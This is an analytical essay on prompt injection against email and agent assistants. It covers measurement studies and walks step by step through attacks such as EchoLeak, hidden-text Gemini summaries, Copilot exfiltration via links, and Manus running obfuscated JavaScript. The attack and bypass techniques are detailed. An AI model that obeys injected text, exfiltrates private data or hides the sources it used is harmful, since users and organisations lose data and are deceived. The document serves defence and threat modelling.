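# Prompt injection and the reliability of a model's own judgement as a security control

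## What prompt injection is and what a security control must do

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker places instructions in text that the model processes, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or its developer. The instructions can be in an email, a web page, a CV or a code comment.

A language model is a program that continues text. It receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes which token is likely to come next, appends it and repeats. The sequence usually has several authors. The developer of a product writes the opening part, the system prompt, which sets out the product's task and rules. The user then types a request, and the software often adds material for the model to work on, such as an email the user wants summarised. Markers show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too,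 and the model receives everything as one stream. Untrusted content is any text in that stream that neither the developer nor the user wrote or vouches for.

Many models can now also act by using tools, which are functions such as one that searches a mailbox. The surrounding software gives the model a list of tools, and the model can generate a tool call, which is a request to run one of them. The software runs the function and adds the result to the stream, and the model continues from there. A model that uses tools this way is called an agent.

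A hypothetical mailbox assistant reads the 100,000 emails that an organisation receives each day, summarises them for staff, searches old mail and can send replies. Ten of each day's emails contain injections. Anyone who knows an address at the organisation can put text into the assistant's input, and the assistant can both read years of private mail and send text out. If it follows an injected instruction, it could send private data to an attacker, which is called exfiltration. The operator has to decide whether the model's own judgement, or a second model's, can be relied on to stop those ten emails.

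### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples of prompts for GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to disregard the request and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), which pointed out that developers were already building products the same way, by joining their own prompts to whatever a user typed. By the end of that week, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat the older attacks on web software but had no reliable way to beat this one.

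Goodside's examples show direct prompt injection, in which the person typing the input overrides the developer's instructions. Indirect prompt injection works through content that the model fetches or receives to work on, such as an email, a document, a web page or the result of a tool call. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Their attacker, without touching the application, plants text where the model will probably retrieve it when an innocent user asks for something. They demonstrated such attacks on Bing's GPT-4-based chat, code-completion engines and test applications of their own. The threats they listed included assistants that read mail and send private data away, injections that spread from one mailbox to the next, and summaries that misreport what a document contains. Researchers have since carried out attacks of this kind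 on commercial email tools.

Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which the user tries to bypass the model's safety training and get an answer that the developer trained it to refuse. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, complained that people kept using one term for the other. By his test, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text.

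An injection in the mailbox assistant's input may contain an instruction to forward a message, which is an ordinary request for an email assistant. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little here, because the request is harmless in itself and only its source is wrong. According to the security vendor Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, both OWASP, a software-security organisation, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A buyer of "prompt injection protection" should therefore ask whether the vendor tested against jailbreaking or against injected instructions like this one.

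### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input, such as a username, into a string of SQL. If the visitor types a quotation mark that closes the username, followed by a command to delete a table, the database deletes the table.

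Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. They write the query with a placeholder where the username will go. The database engine parses this template, which fixes the query's structure as a search for rows of a table in which a given column equals some value. The software binds the visitor's input to the placeholder only after parsing, so the input can only be a value to compare. If a username contains a delete command, the database compares it like any other username and finds no match. No part of the system has to recognise that the input is malicious. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern, that "detection lost and structure won", across several older flaws in which data could pass for commands.

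Willison hoped for an equivalent in which a model would take the developer's instructions through one parameter and blocks of data through another. OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for instruction and input, but injections in the input field still worked. In April 2023, Willison added a note to his original post that such "parameterized prompts" looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models.

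The obstacle, as Narisetty and colleagues explain, is that natural language has no grammar that separates orders from data. SQL does, so a parser can tell a command from a value. "Please send me the March invoice" is an order to a mailbox assistant when its user types it, but only text to summarise when it appears in a supplier's email. The wording is the same in both cases, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear in the input.

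Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this observation into a theorem. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, through one lookup table for trusted and untrusted text alike, so the word "send" produces the same vector whether the developer or an attacker wrote it. Suppose an ideal observer sees a vector from inside the model and must guess whose text it came from, with both sources equally likely. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

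$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - TV)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two distributions of vectors differ. It is 0 when they coincide and 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a distance of 0.98 the best possible observer still errs once in a hundred guesses. Pant and colleagues add two further points: untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides on tool calls, and a finite amount of training cannot certify a model's behaviour over the unlimited ways of encoding the same content. They conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention.

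The argument is weaker for the deeper layers of the network than for the lookup table, where the overlap is obvious. In the deeper layers, where the model has mixed each token with its context and where the decision forms, the paper assumes the overlap, and a developer who trains a model to keep the two kinds of text apart is trying to make that assumption false. The point about finite training holds even if the developer succeeds, but it concerns only guarantees. The owner of the mailbox assistant cannot use it to work out whether the model will fail once in ten attempts or once in a million. The preprint is more useful for its list of designs to which the theorem does not apply, including separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, and ordinary software outside the model that decides which tool calls may run.

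### Measuring the missing boundary

In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) measure how well models distinguish instructions from data. Their opening example is an email client built on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. The system prompt forbids the client to act on any request in an email. A colleague named Daniel writes about a team event and asks for a reply to confirm. The user asks the client to summarise the email, but the model sends Daniel a confirmation. Daniel's email was not an attack, since he meant his request for the user.

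For the measurement itself they built SEP, a dataset of 9,160 items. Each item consists of a task, a text to perform it on and a probe, which is an elementary question with a one-word answer that would hardly occur otherwise. In one item the task is to classify the sentiment of a statement about a product launch, and the probe asks what one calls a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as more text to classify. Zverev and colleagues call such a word a witness. They run every item twice, once with the probe among the instructions, where the model ought to answer it, and once with the probe inside the data, where it ought not to. Write $n_I$ for the number of items in which the witness appears in the instruction run, and $n_{I \setminus D}$ for the number in which it appears in the instruction run but not in the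 data run. Then

$$\text{separation} = \frac{n_{I \setminus D}}{n_I}, \qquad \text{utility} = \frac{n_I}{9160}.$$

A model that never followed instructions in its data would have a separation score of 100%. A model could also reach that score by answering nothing, since it would then not act on the probes in its data. The utility score guards against this.

Without countermeasures, the nine models scored between 13.3% (Phi-3) and 73.2% (Gemma-2B, a small Google model). GPT-4 scored 20.8%, so of the probes that it could answer, it answered about four in five when it should have left them alone. GPT-3.5, its less capable predecessor, scored 56.6%. Zverev and colleagues suspect that weaker models separate better only because they struggle to do two tasks at once. The researchers then tried three remedies: searching for the best prompt wording, using an optimisation procedure to find a string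 of tokens that improves separation, and fine-tuning the models, that is, training them further on examples of the desired behaviour. The averages below are for the seven models other than the two GPTs.

| Remedy | Separation score | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best prompt wording | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Optimised token string | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5% | 50.0% |

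Fine-tuning brought the separation score of Llama-2, a Meta model, to 93.3%, but its utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5% because it had largely stopped answering simple questions in its instructions. GPT-4 was the exception, as a well-chosen prompt raised its separation score to 95.3% and its utility to 96.6%. Zverev and colleagues caution against making much of this result because they used GPT-4 to generate the dataset. At 95.3% separation, GPT-4 still obeyed several hundred probes in its data.

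The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores do not describe what developers sell in late 2026. The experiment put instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's turn, but developers train models to obey the user's turn as well, so the scores without a remedy understate how well models separate instructions from data. *SecOPD* (2026) adds that looking for witness words can overcount the instructions a model follows, since the witness may sit inside a longer word or the model may quote an instruction without following it. A bias in the other direction matters more for security. The probes are innocent questions that nobody designed to get past a defence, so the separation score measures how often a model slips on ordinary text, not on text an attacker wrote to make it slip.

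Researchers often test attacks on agents in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment that simulates a workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. The workspace has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, and is the closest of the four to the mailbox assistant. It pairs 40 user tasks with 6 attacker goals, for 240 test cases; all four settings together have 97 user tasks and 629 test cases. The injection sits where a stranger's text would naturally appear, for example in the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the environment to see, for example, whether the agent sent the forbidden email. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a model as judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too.

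AgentDojo measures the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task correctly despite an attack, and the attack success rate, here the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is reached. The benchmark has grown and is still in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairings of user task and attack, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in the four settings. Debenedetti and colleagues designed it as a framework for others to extend with new attacks, since a defence can easily stop any one fixed attack without being robust. According to Narisetty and colleagues, much of the literature has nonetheless treated it as a static benchmark, with a fixed set of attacks written before the defence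 under test.

### What makes a security control dependable

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that a language model has no internal distinction between instructions and data and only predicts the next token. Developers try to add the distinction by detecting injections, training models to prefer instructions over data, or marking the data as data. Because the underlying technology lacks it, he argues, they may never fully mitigate prompt injection as they did SQL injection. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that an attacker without its privileges tricks into using them on the attacker's behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they cannot fix a language model. He therefore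 recommends that they reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an attack, and says that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

A model trained to predict the next token might still learn the distinction. People learn to tell an order from a quoted order without any grammar that marks the difference, and GPT-4's 95.3% suggests that models can learn something similar. David C's "may never" allows for that possibility. But even a strong learned tendency has exceptions that nobody can list in advance, and whether those exceptions are acceptable depends on what the safeguard is for.

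A security control is a measure that keeps an attacker from reaching a goal or limits the harm if the attacker reaches it. A dependable control still works when the attacker knows how it works. Narisetty and colleagues assume in their threat model that the attacker knows the system's design, including its defences, and can revise the attack as often as needed, but cannot alter the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules. The parameterised query meets this standard easily, since a visitor who reads its source code learns nothing useful. A model-side check, meaning any safeguard whose verdict depends on a model reading the attacker's text, starts from a weaker position because the attacker writes part of the input on which the verdict is based.

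A dependable control also fails within known limits, so its owner can work out the worst outcome in advance. Suppose the mailbox assistant's sending function accepts only addresses inside the organisation. A hijacked assistant could still write misleading summaries or pester the staff, but it could not use that function to mail the archive to a stranger. Where the model's judgement is the only safeguard, David C advises assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. For the mailbox assistant, that means the attacker could read all the old mail and send it anywhere.

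Security engineers have long asked for fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses anything that no rule expressly permits. Software around a model can easily provide part of this. If a detector (a separate model that labels inputs, outputs or actions as injected or clean) crashes or times out, the software can hold the email back. It is harder to handle a detector that runs normally but gives the wrong answer. A successful injection raises no error, and the "clean" label has the same format as on any other email, so nothing triggers the safe default.

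All three requirements concern the worst case, but model developers mostly measure the average case. Accuracy is an average over a sample of inputs, and it can be badly misleading for the mailbox assistant. A check that labelled every email clean would correctly label about 99,990 of every 100,000 emails, an accuracy of 99.99%, and would stop no attacks. The share of injections stopped is a better measure, but it is also an average. The assistant receives about 300 injections a month. If it resists 99% of injections, so that each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds within the month is about 95%.

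Assuming that attempts are independent favours the defender, because attackers learn from what failed. Willison (2024) observed that lowering an attacker's chance of finding an exploit just means that they try harder until they find one that works. Worst-case security is judged by how the control handles the email that such an attacker finally sends. If that email gets the archive out, the failure of the previous 299 does not undo the leak.

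## Tracing how an email or document takes over the assistant that reads it

An email that leaks the archive has passed through several stages, and a safeguard could have stopped it at any of them. The email arrives, and the recipient overlooks the injected text because the sender has hidden it or because nobody reads that far down. Software then puts the text into the model's input, the model follows it as an instruction, and something happens that the recipient never asked for.

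That final effect takes one of two forms. The attacker may change only what the assistant writes, for example by putting a false warning or request in a summary to deceive its reader. Or the attacker may get the assistant to take an action, such as sending a message, running a program or handing over private data. The operator of the mailbox assistant has to distinguish the two because an unauthorised action usually passes through a point that ordinary software can monitor, while a falsified summary looks like the text staff expect to see.

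### How the text arrives and stays out of sight

An assistant that outsiders cannot use may still read email they send. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, takes questions only from an organisation's own staff, but *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers got it to read their text by sending an email from outside. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the security company Zenity Labs turned five AI browsers against their users. These browsers have a built-in assistant that reads pages and fills in forms. A calendar invitation or a link under a social media post worked as well as an email, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*.

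Most business email uses HTML, the markup language of web pages. The recipient's mail program displays the formatted result, but an assistant may give the model the raw markup, including text the recipient can't see. The easiest way for an attacker to hide text is to give it a font size of zero, make it white on a white background or fully transparent, or position it outside the visible page. Attackers can also put text in HTML comments, which are notes for programmers that mail programs do not display.

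Attackers can also disguise instructions with Base64 or zero-width characters. Base64 is a standard encoding that rewrites any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The result looks random to a person, but a model can often decode it or write a short program that does. Zero-width characters are valid but invisible, so an attacker can scatter them through a word so that a filter may not recognise it. A related set, the Unicode tag characters, can spell out an entire invisible message. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that the email-security company Barracuda had often found comments, invisible styling, Base64 and zero-width characters in emails with hidden instructions.

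Most of the hidden text that researchers have found in real phishing emails was aimed at the filters that scan email before delivery, rather than at the assistant that reads it. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes hidden text in over a million retail-themed scam emails. Microsoft (2026) found a high-volume campaign that used tag characters to split words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise them. The email-security company Sublime Security found phishing emails padded with an invisible newsletter or, in one case, an invisible romance novel, apparently to make an AI-based filter classify the whole message as harmless. In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks—not for humans, but AI*, a Sublime engineer counted a few dozen cases in one week but said, "We did not see it work".

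Some senders go further and include instructions for the filter itself. An email of September 6, 2025, disguised as an invoice from Booking.com, contained hidden text instructing any language model that scanned it to classify it as benign. The attachment exploited a Windows flaw to run the attacker's code. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* gives no indication of whether the instruction worked on any scanner. The email is still relevant to an operator who plans to put a second model in front of the mailbox assistant, because the sender plainly expected a model to scan it.

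An operator can use ordinary software to strip invisible text from an email before the model reads it. This blocks an easy and popular method of injection, but not all injection. Dennis Xu, an analyst at Gartner, asked in IT Brew's *In summary* (2025) what would happen if the attacker put a visible command in a 20-page email, or made the font grey instead of white. People mainly ask for summaries of emails they do not want to read, so an attacker can often hide a visible command in a long message.

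### How the assistant comes to read it

When a user clicks a button to summarise an email, its text goes straight into the model's input. The mailbox assistant is even easier to attack because it summarises every incoming email automatically. An attack is harder when the assistant searches old mail, because it fetches only a handful of emails out of perhaps millions. If a member of staff asks how the firm handles travel claims, for example, the attacker's email has no effect unless it is among those fetched.

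Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, complain that earlier research mostly skipped this step, for example by having the test user ask about the "latest email" and making the malicious email the latest. They tested it directly. Search software of this kind converts each text into an embedding, a vector placed so that texts about similar things point in similar directions. It converts the user's question $q$ in the same way and fetches the texts that lie closest. Chang and colleagues divide the attacker's text into a short opening $x$, whose only job is to get the text fetched, and the injected instruction $a$. The combined text scores

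$$f(x) = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(x + a)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(x + a)\rVert}$$

where $E$ is the embedding model and $x + a$ means the two pieces joined. The score is the cosine of the angle between question and text, and it reaches 1 when they point the same way. In the experiments the software passed on the five highest-scoring texts, so the attacker's text had to beat all but four of the honest ones.

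The attacker cannot see the mailbox and does not know what score is enough for retrieval, so the method pushes $f(x)$ as high as it can. It draws a batch of random openings, scores them through the embedding model's public interface, keeps the best, makes their tokens more likely in the next batch, and repeats. Without an optimised opening, searches with natural questions never returned the injected text in any of the 11 document collections. Adding an optimised opening of as few as ten tokens made searches return it nearly every time, across eight embedding models, at a cost starting at $0.21 per question.

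Chang and colleagues then tested the complete attack. A user asked for a summary of emails on a common subject that many genuine messages in the mailbox already covered. In about 80% of trials, one poisoned email led a group of cooperating agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to run a script that sent out SSH keys, which give access to servers. Newer models may follow such an instruction less often, but the finding about retrieval does not depend on the model that writes the answer. The attacker must still guess roughly what someone will ask and be able to query the embedding model that the target uses.

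Ravia's team did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so they tried a cruder method. Search software often cuts a long email into chunks and indexes each one separately, so they wrote one long email with headings on topics employees ask about, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions under each. Ravia reports that Copilot then fetched the email for questions on various topics, but gives no rate. The "never" of Chang and colleagues therefore applies to an attacker who makes no effort to match the question, and a few well-chosen headings may be enough to get an email fetched.

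### Falsified summaries

On July 10, 2025, 0din, a platform that pays researchers for flaws in AI products, published *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025). It describes an attack on Google's Gemini for Workspace that needs no link or attachment. The attacker adds white text in font size zero to an email. The text addresses Gemini by name, sits inside a tag that imitates an administrator's command, and instructs Gemini to end its answer with a warning that the user's password has been stolen, along with a telephone number to call. Gmail displays the text as blank space, but when the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Gemini reads the markup and adds the warning to its summary, where it appears to come from Google.

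Figueroa attributes part of the effect to the imitation tag, which Gemini supposedly treats as a command of higher priority. The post doesn't compare results with and without the tag, so this explanation is a guess, though the demonstration itself is clear enough. A Google spokesman told IT Brew that the company had not seen active attacks using the method. The attack still worked when Kev Breen of the security firm Immersive repeated it on July 15, but Gemini's output began with a statement that the email included a hidden warning in its signature. The model had in some sense detected that the text was hidden, but it still reproduced the warning, and a worried reader could easily take the opening statement as confirmation that the warning was genuine.

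The security company Permiso ran similar tests on Microsoft Copilot and published them on March 12, 2026, in *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*. The tests compared three places where a user can ask for a summary: Outlook's Summarize button, Outlook's Copilot chat pane, and Copilot in Teams. In the simplest test, the email contained little except a blunt instruction to Copilot, which flagged the content and refused to summarise it.

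The researchers then surrounded the instruction with ordinary business text, and the three places no longer behaved alike. The Summarize button sometimes ignored the instruction and gave a normal summary, and sometimes included fragments of the injected text. The chat pane in Outlook usually ignored or refused the instruction, but in some mail programs it obeyed. Copilot in Teams was the most compliant and produced a normal summary with the attacker's text at the end. Little more was needed to make the summary end in a false security alert with a link to "verify" the user's identity.

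Permiso doesn't report how many trials it ran, so we can't turn "more cautious" into a rate. Still, an operator who tests a defence in one of the three interfaces learns little about the other two. All three carry the same product name, and users have no reason to think that one is safer than another. The blunt instruction, which a tester in a hurry would try first, was the only one that Copilot reliably caught.

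A later test went past falsified text. Instructions in the email led Copilot to announce that it would look up the user's last two Teams messages with a named colleague. In cases that Permiso observed, Copilot then placed recent internal material of this kind inside a link that the attacker had supplied. If the user clicked the link, the material would travel to the attacker's server as part of the address. Permiso is careful to call this a risk and no guarantee of theft, because the outcome depends on the user's permissions, on how the program displays links, and on other controls such as link scanning. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour five days after the first report in January, finished its repairs on March 11 and listed the flaw as CVE-2026-26133. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.)

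Researchers staged all of these attacks on their own accounts, but Barracuda's research of October 7, 2026, concerns emails that criminals sent. The sample Barracuda analysed looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it get past filters that judge a message by its sender's reputation. It carried a hidden instruction for the assistant and a password-protected attachment for the human, with the password in the message. Such attachments are a common way to deliver malware because security software cannot easily open them. If the recipient had ignored the email, the assistant's summary could have presented it as legitimate or urgent and sent them back to it.

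Barracuda also described an invoice whose hidden text told the summarising model to add a priority action that changed a supplier's payment details, and a CV whose hidden text told a screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the magazine reports no case in which an assistant obeyed. There is good evidence that criminals now write emails to target both a person and an AI assistant, but no evidence yet of how often these attacks succeed. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) put the confirmed victims of prompt injection at only a handful as of May 2026. That count is probably low for falsified summaries in particular, since someone who rings a false support line will report a telephone scam and may never learn that the number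 came from an injected instruction.

### EchoLeak, step by step

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of the company Aim Security, found a way to get private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email. It named the attack EchoLeak, and the catalogue lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Copilot at the time ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Before answering a question it searched the user's mailbox, files, internal web pages and Teams chats, and put what it found into the model's input. Ravia sets out how the attack moved through the product:

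1. The attacker sends the email. Microsoft runs a classifier, a detector in the terms used here, that should keep injections from reaching the model at all. The email gets past it because its instructions read as if they were meant for the human recipient. They never mention Copilot, AI or an assistant.
2. Some time later the user asks Copilot an everyday work question. One of the email's many headings matches, and Copilot fetches that part of the email together with genuine internal documents.
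3. The model follows the instructions, which tell it to pick out the most sensitive information in its input and build it into a web address on the attacker's server.
4. Copilot removes links to outside sites from its answers. But Markdown, the notation in which the model formats its text, has two ways to write a link, one with the address in place and one with the address on a separate line further down. The filter recognises only the first, and the attacker's instructions ask for the second.
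5. The model writes the address as the source of an image. A browser loads images by itself, so the user has no need to click.
6. The page's security policy tells the browser to load images only from a list of approved sites, and the attacker's is not among them. A Microsoft Teams address is, however, and the service behind it fetches any other address it receives. The browser asks Teams for the image, Teams asks the attacker's server, and the private data arrives as part of the request.

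The email also included an instruction that its "recipient" never mention the email, for compliance reasons, so Copilot left it out of the sources listed under the answer. The user would have seen the answer but no sign that the email had shaped it.

Before it found the Teams address, Aim Labs had a working version of the attack that used an address on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal web pages, but the user first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams address removed that step, which is why the researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click attack, although the user still had to ask Copilot something that brought the email up. According to the timeline in Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Microsoft deployed a complete fix on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and the flaw became public on June 11. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click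 AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft confirmed to Aim Labs that no customers were affected. Aim Labs published no success rate. It also sells guardrails against attacks of this type, which is a reason to discount its more sweeping claims about them, but there is little reason to doubt the attack chain itself, since Microsoft confirmed the flaw.

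Microsoft's classifier failed at the first step, in a way that should worry anyone who relies on such a check. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training data, and more data might well help. But nearly every work email contains a request, and the EchoLeak email got past the classifier by looking like an ordinary one. The Gemini attack depended on an instruction that named the model and was written as if it came from an administrator. A detector can learn to spot those two features, but it has much less to detect if an attacker leaves them out.

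Ravia proposes a different sign of an attack, the "scope violation", in which untrusted text causes the model to draw on trusted data without the user's consent. The EchoLeak email, for example, came from outside the organisation but told the model to use information from beyond the email. The term is helpful for describing what went wrong, but it is less certain that a program can detect a scope violation, because a customer's harmless request to check last month's correspondence also refers to data outside the email.

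The later steps in the chain defeated two ordinary software controls, a link filter and a list of approved image sites, neither of which tried to judge anyone's intentions. The filter missed a second notation for links, and the list included a site that would fetch URLs for anyone. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes nearly the same mistake in another product. Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, let images load from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and a form stores any data included in a request for its URL. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an injection in one message led the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to the attacker's form.

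Enforcement outside the model can also fail, so an operator should not assume that a rule works because it exists. Once Microsoft knew of the second notation, though, it could extend the filter and check the result against the definition of the format. Requests phrased to seem addressed to a human are harder to guard against in this way, because no definition covers all the possible phrasings.

### Manus and the warning that came too late

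Manus is an agent that can run programs on its own computer and connect to services such as Gmail. In October 2026, the security company Salt Labs reported on how Manus handled hostile email. In the first test, Manus identified a hidden instruction in a message as malicious and told the user.

Salt Labs was more critical of the agent's behaviour. Its researchers, quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, said Manus had begun to follow the email's instructions instead of treating the email as passive data, and stopped only because a security mechanism recognised the action as potentially dangerous. If they are right, the protection depended wholly on that mechanism recognising the danger, and an attacker only had to find something it would not recognise in time.

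The researchers tried several disguises, including Base64 that the agent would decode and run with a Python program. The one that worked was JSFuck, a way of writing valid JavaScript using only a few punctuation marks, such as brackets and plus signs. Manus apparently set out to decode the text in order to display it, and it did the decoding by running the code on the server. The user saw the warning that the email was malicious only after the code had run.

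Salt Labs deliberately used a harmless payload, a basic statement, so the test showed that an email could run code inside the agent's environment but did not demonstrate theft. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug-bounty programme and says it no longer works. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an earlier test that gives some idea of what such access can lead to. An injection caused Manus to open its internal code editor to the internet and send the address and password to the attacker. The tool that opened the connection did not require human confirmation.

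Manus eventually labelled both of Salt Labs' emails malicious, so an evaluation that recorded only the labels would count two successes. Its judgement worked as a security control only once, because it labelled the second email after the attack had taken effect. This is hard to avoid with obfuscated text when the agent has to decode the text to find out what it is and its decoding tool can also execute it.

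### Tracing the mailbox assistant

Willison (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that he had already seen attacks of this type in a dozen products. They share a condition he calls the lethal trifecta: the system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can write, and can send data out. An operator can use these three conditions to review the mailbox assistant, listing every source of untrusted content, all the private data the assistant can reach, and every way it can send data out, then marking the points between them where a check would have to act.

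It is best to do this task by task, since the assistant's exposure changes with what it is doing.

| Task | Untrusted content | Private data in reach | Ways out | Where a check would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a new email | The email, its invisible markup, its attachments | That email, or the whole archive if the search tool is switched on | Links and images in the summary; whatever the reader does next | Before the model reads the email; before a search runs; before the summary appears |
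| Answer a question from old mail | Every outside email that the search returns | All the mail returned, plus the conversation so far | Links and images in the answer; whatever the reader does next | Before the search results reach the model; before the answer appears |
| Send a reply | The email under reply and anything fetched for the draft | The same mail, plus any further search | The reply's recipients, text and attachments | Before each search runs; before the message leaves |

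Some untrusted content is easy to miss. An email from a colleague counts as untrusted if it forwards or quotes a message from outside, and the colleague's address makes any injection in it look safer than it is. The archive may contain injections sent before the operator installed the assistant. Attachments, subject lines and senders' display names all reach the model as text.

Ways out for data are even harder to list, because several of them do not look like sending anything. In EchoLeak, the model wrote an answer without making a tool call to transmit the data, and the browser then sent the data out. The security company PromptArmor found another way out in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that asks for a human's approval before sensitive actions. The agent could send a message to the user's own mailbox without approval, presumably because this seemed harmless. Injected instructions made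 it send such a message, and when the user opened it, the message triggered requests that carried files to the attacker's server. The mailbox assistant's replies to staff therefore belong in the column of ways out, along with its replies to strangers.

Professional testers work in a similar way. In *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits combined threat modelling, a systematic account of what an attacker could reach and how, with hands-on attacks on Perplexity's AI browser. In one attack, a web page contained a forged user request that authorised the browser's agent to share personal information with a certain site. A second page used that permission in its instructions for summarising. The agent then opened Gmail, collected the contents of the emails and submitted them to the attacker's web address. The untrusted content was on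 a web page, the private data was in a mail account and the data left through the browser's own navigation, so a list that covered only one of these systems would have missed the attack path.

With the lists complete, the operator can trace a single hostile email from arrival to reply. Suppose a stranger sends a message instructing the mailbox assistant to find old emails about a contract and reply with their text. A detector can check the message on arrival, but EchoLeak got past one at this stage. The acting model may then recognise the instruction and ignore it, as Copilot mostly did in Outlook's chat pane but did not in Teams. If the model follows the instruction, it makes one tool call to search the archive and another to send the reply. Software can hold either call and compare it with what the user asked for, and it can refuse a recipient outside the organisation whatever the model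 has concluded. The software must hold the call until the check has finished, as the Manus case shows, because an alarm raised after the reply is sent can only help the investigation.

The operator should note next to each mark on the path whether it is a model-side check. The detector on arrival and the acting model's own restraint are both model-side checks. If they are the only marks before the reply leaves, the archive's safety depends entirely on those two judgements.

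Falsified summaries are harder to catch this way because the attack doesn't need to run a search or send a message. It leaves traces only in the incoming email and the finished summary. Ordinary software can catch some of these attacks by stripping invisible text from the email and holding back any summary that contains a link or telephone number missing from the visible message. The second check would have caught the false Gemini warning. Figueroa recommends a similar filter for telephone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language. But an injection can also make a summary call a fraudulent invoice routine, or leave out the sentence in which a supplier mentions new bank details. Such a summary contains no suspicious string for a program to find. It has to be compared with the original email, and if staff aren't going to do that for 100,000 emails a day, a model has to.

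## Prompting and training a model to ignore embedded instructions

The cheapest model to use as a check is the one that already reads the email. An operator can make that model less likely to follow embedded instructions by changing its input, which requires no access to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A developer can also train the model to ignore such instructions, but either way the check is still model-side.

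Most published measurements of these methods date from 2024 and used models that their developers have since replaced. The results are still useful for comparing methods tested on the same model and for seeing which attacks succeeded, but they are not failure rates for anything on sale in late 2026.

### Warnings, spotlighting and sandwiching

Suppose a supplier's email to the mailbox assistant contains the line "Please send me the March invoice." The user has asked for a summary, so the assistant should report the request without acting on it. The table shows what the model would receive under each prompting method.

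| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Warning | The line unchanged, plus a sentence in the system prompt telling the model not to act on requests in emails |
| Delimiting | `<<Please send me the March invoice.>>` |
| Datamarking | `Please^send^me^the^March^invoice.` |
| Encoding (Base64) | `UGxlYXNlIHNlbmQgbWUgdGhlIE1hcmNoIGludm9pY2Uu` |
| Sandwiching | The line unchanged, followed by a reminder that the task is to summarise the email |

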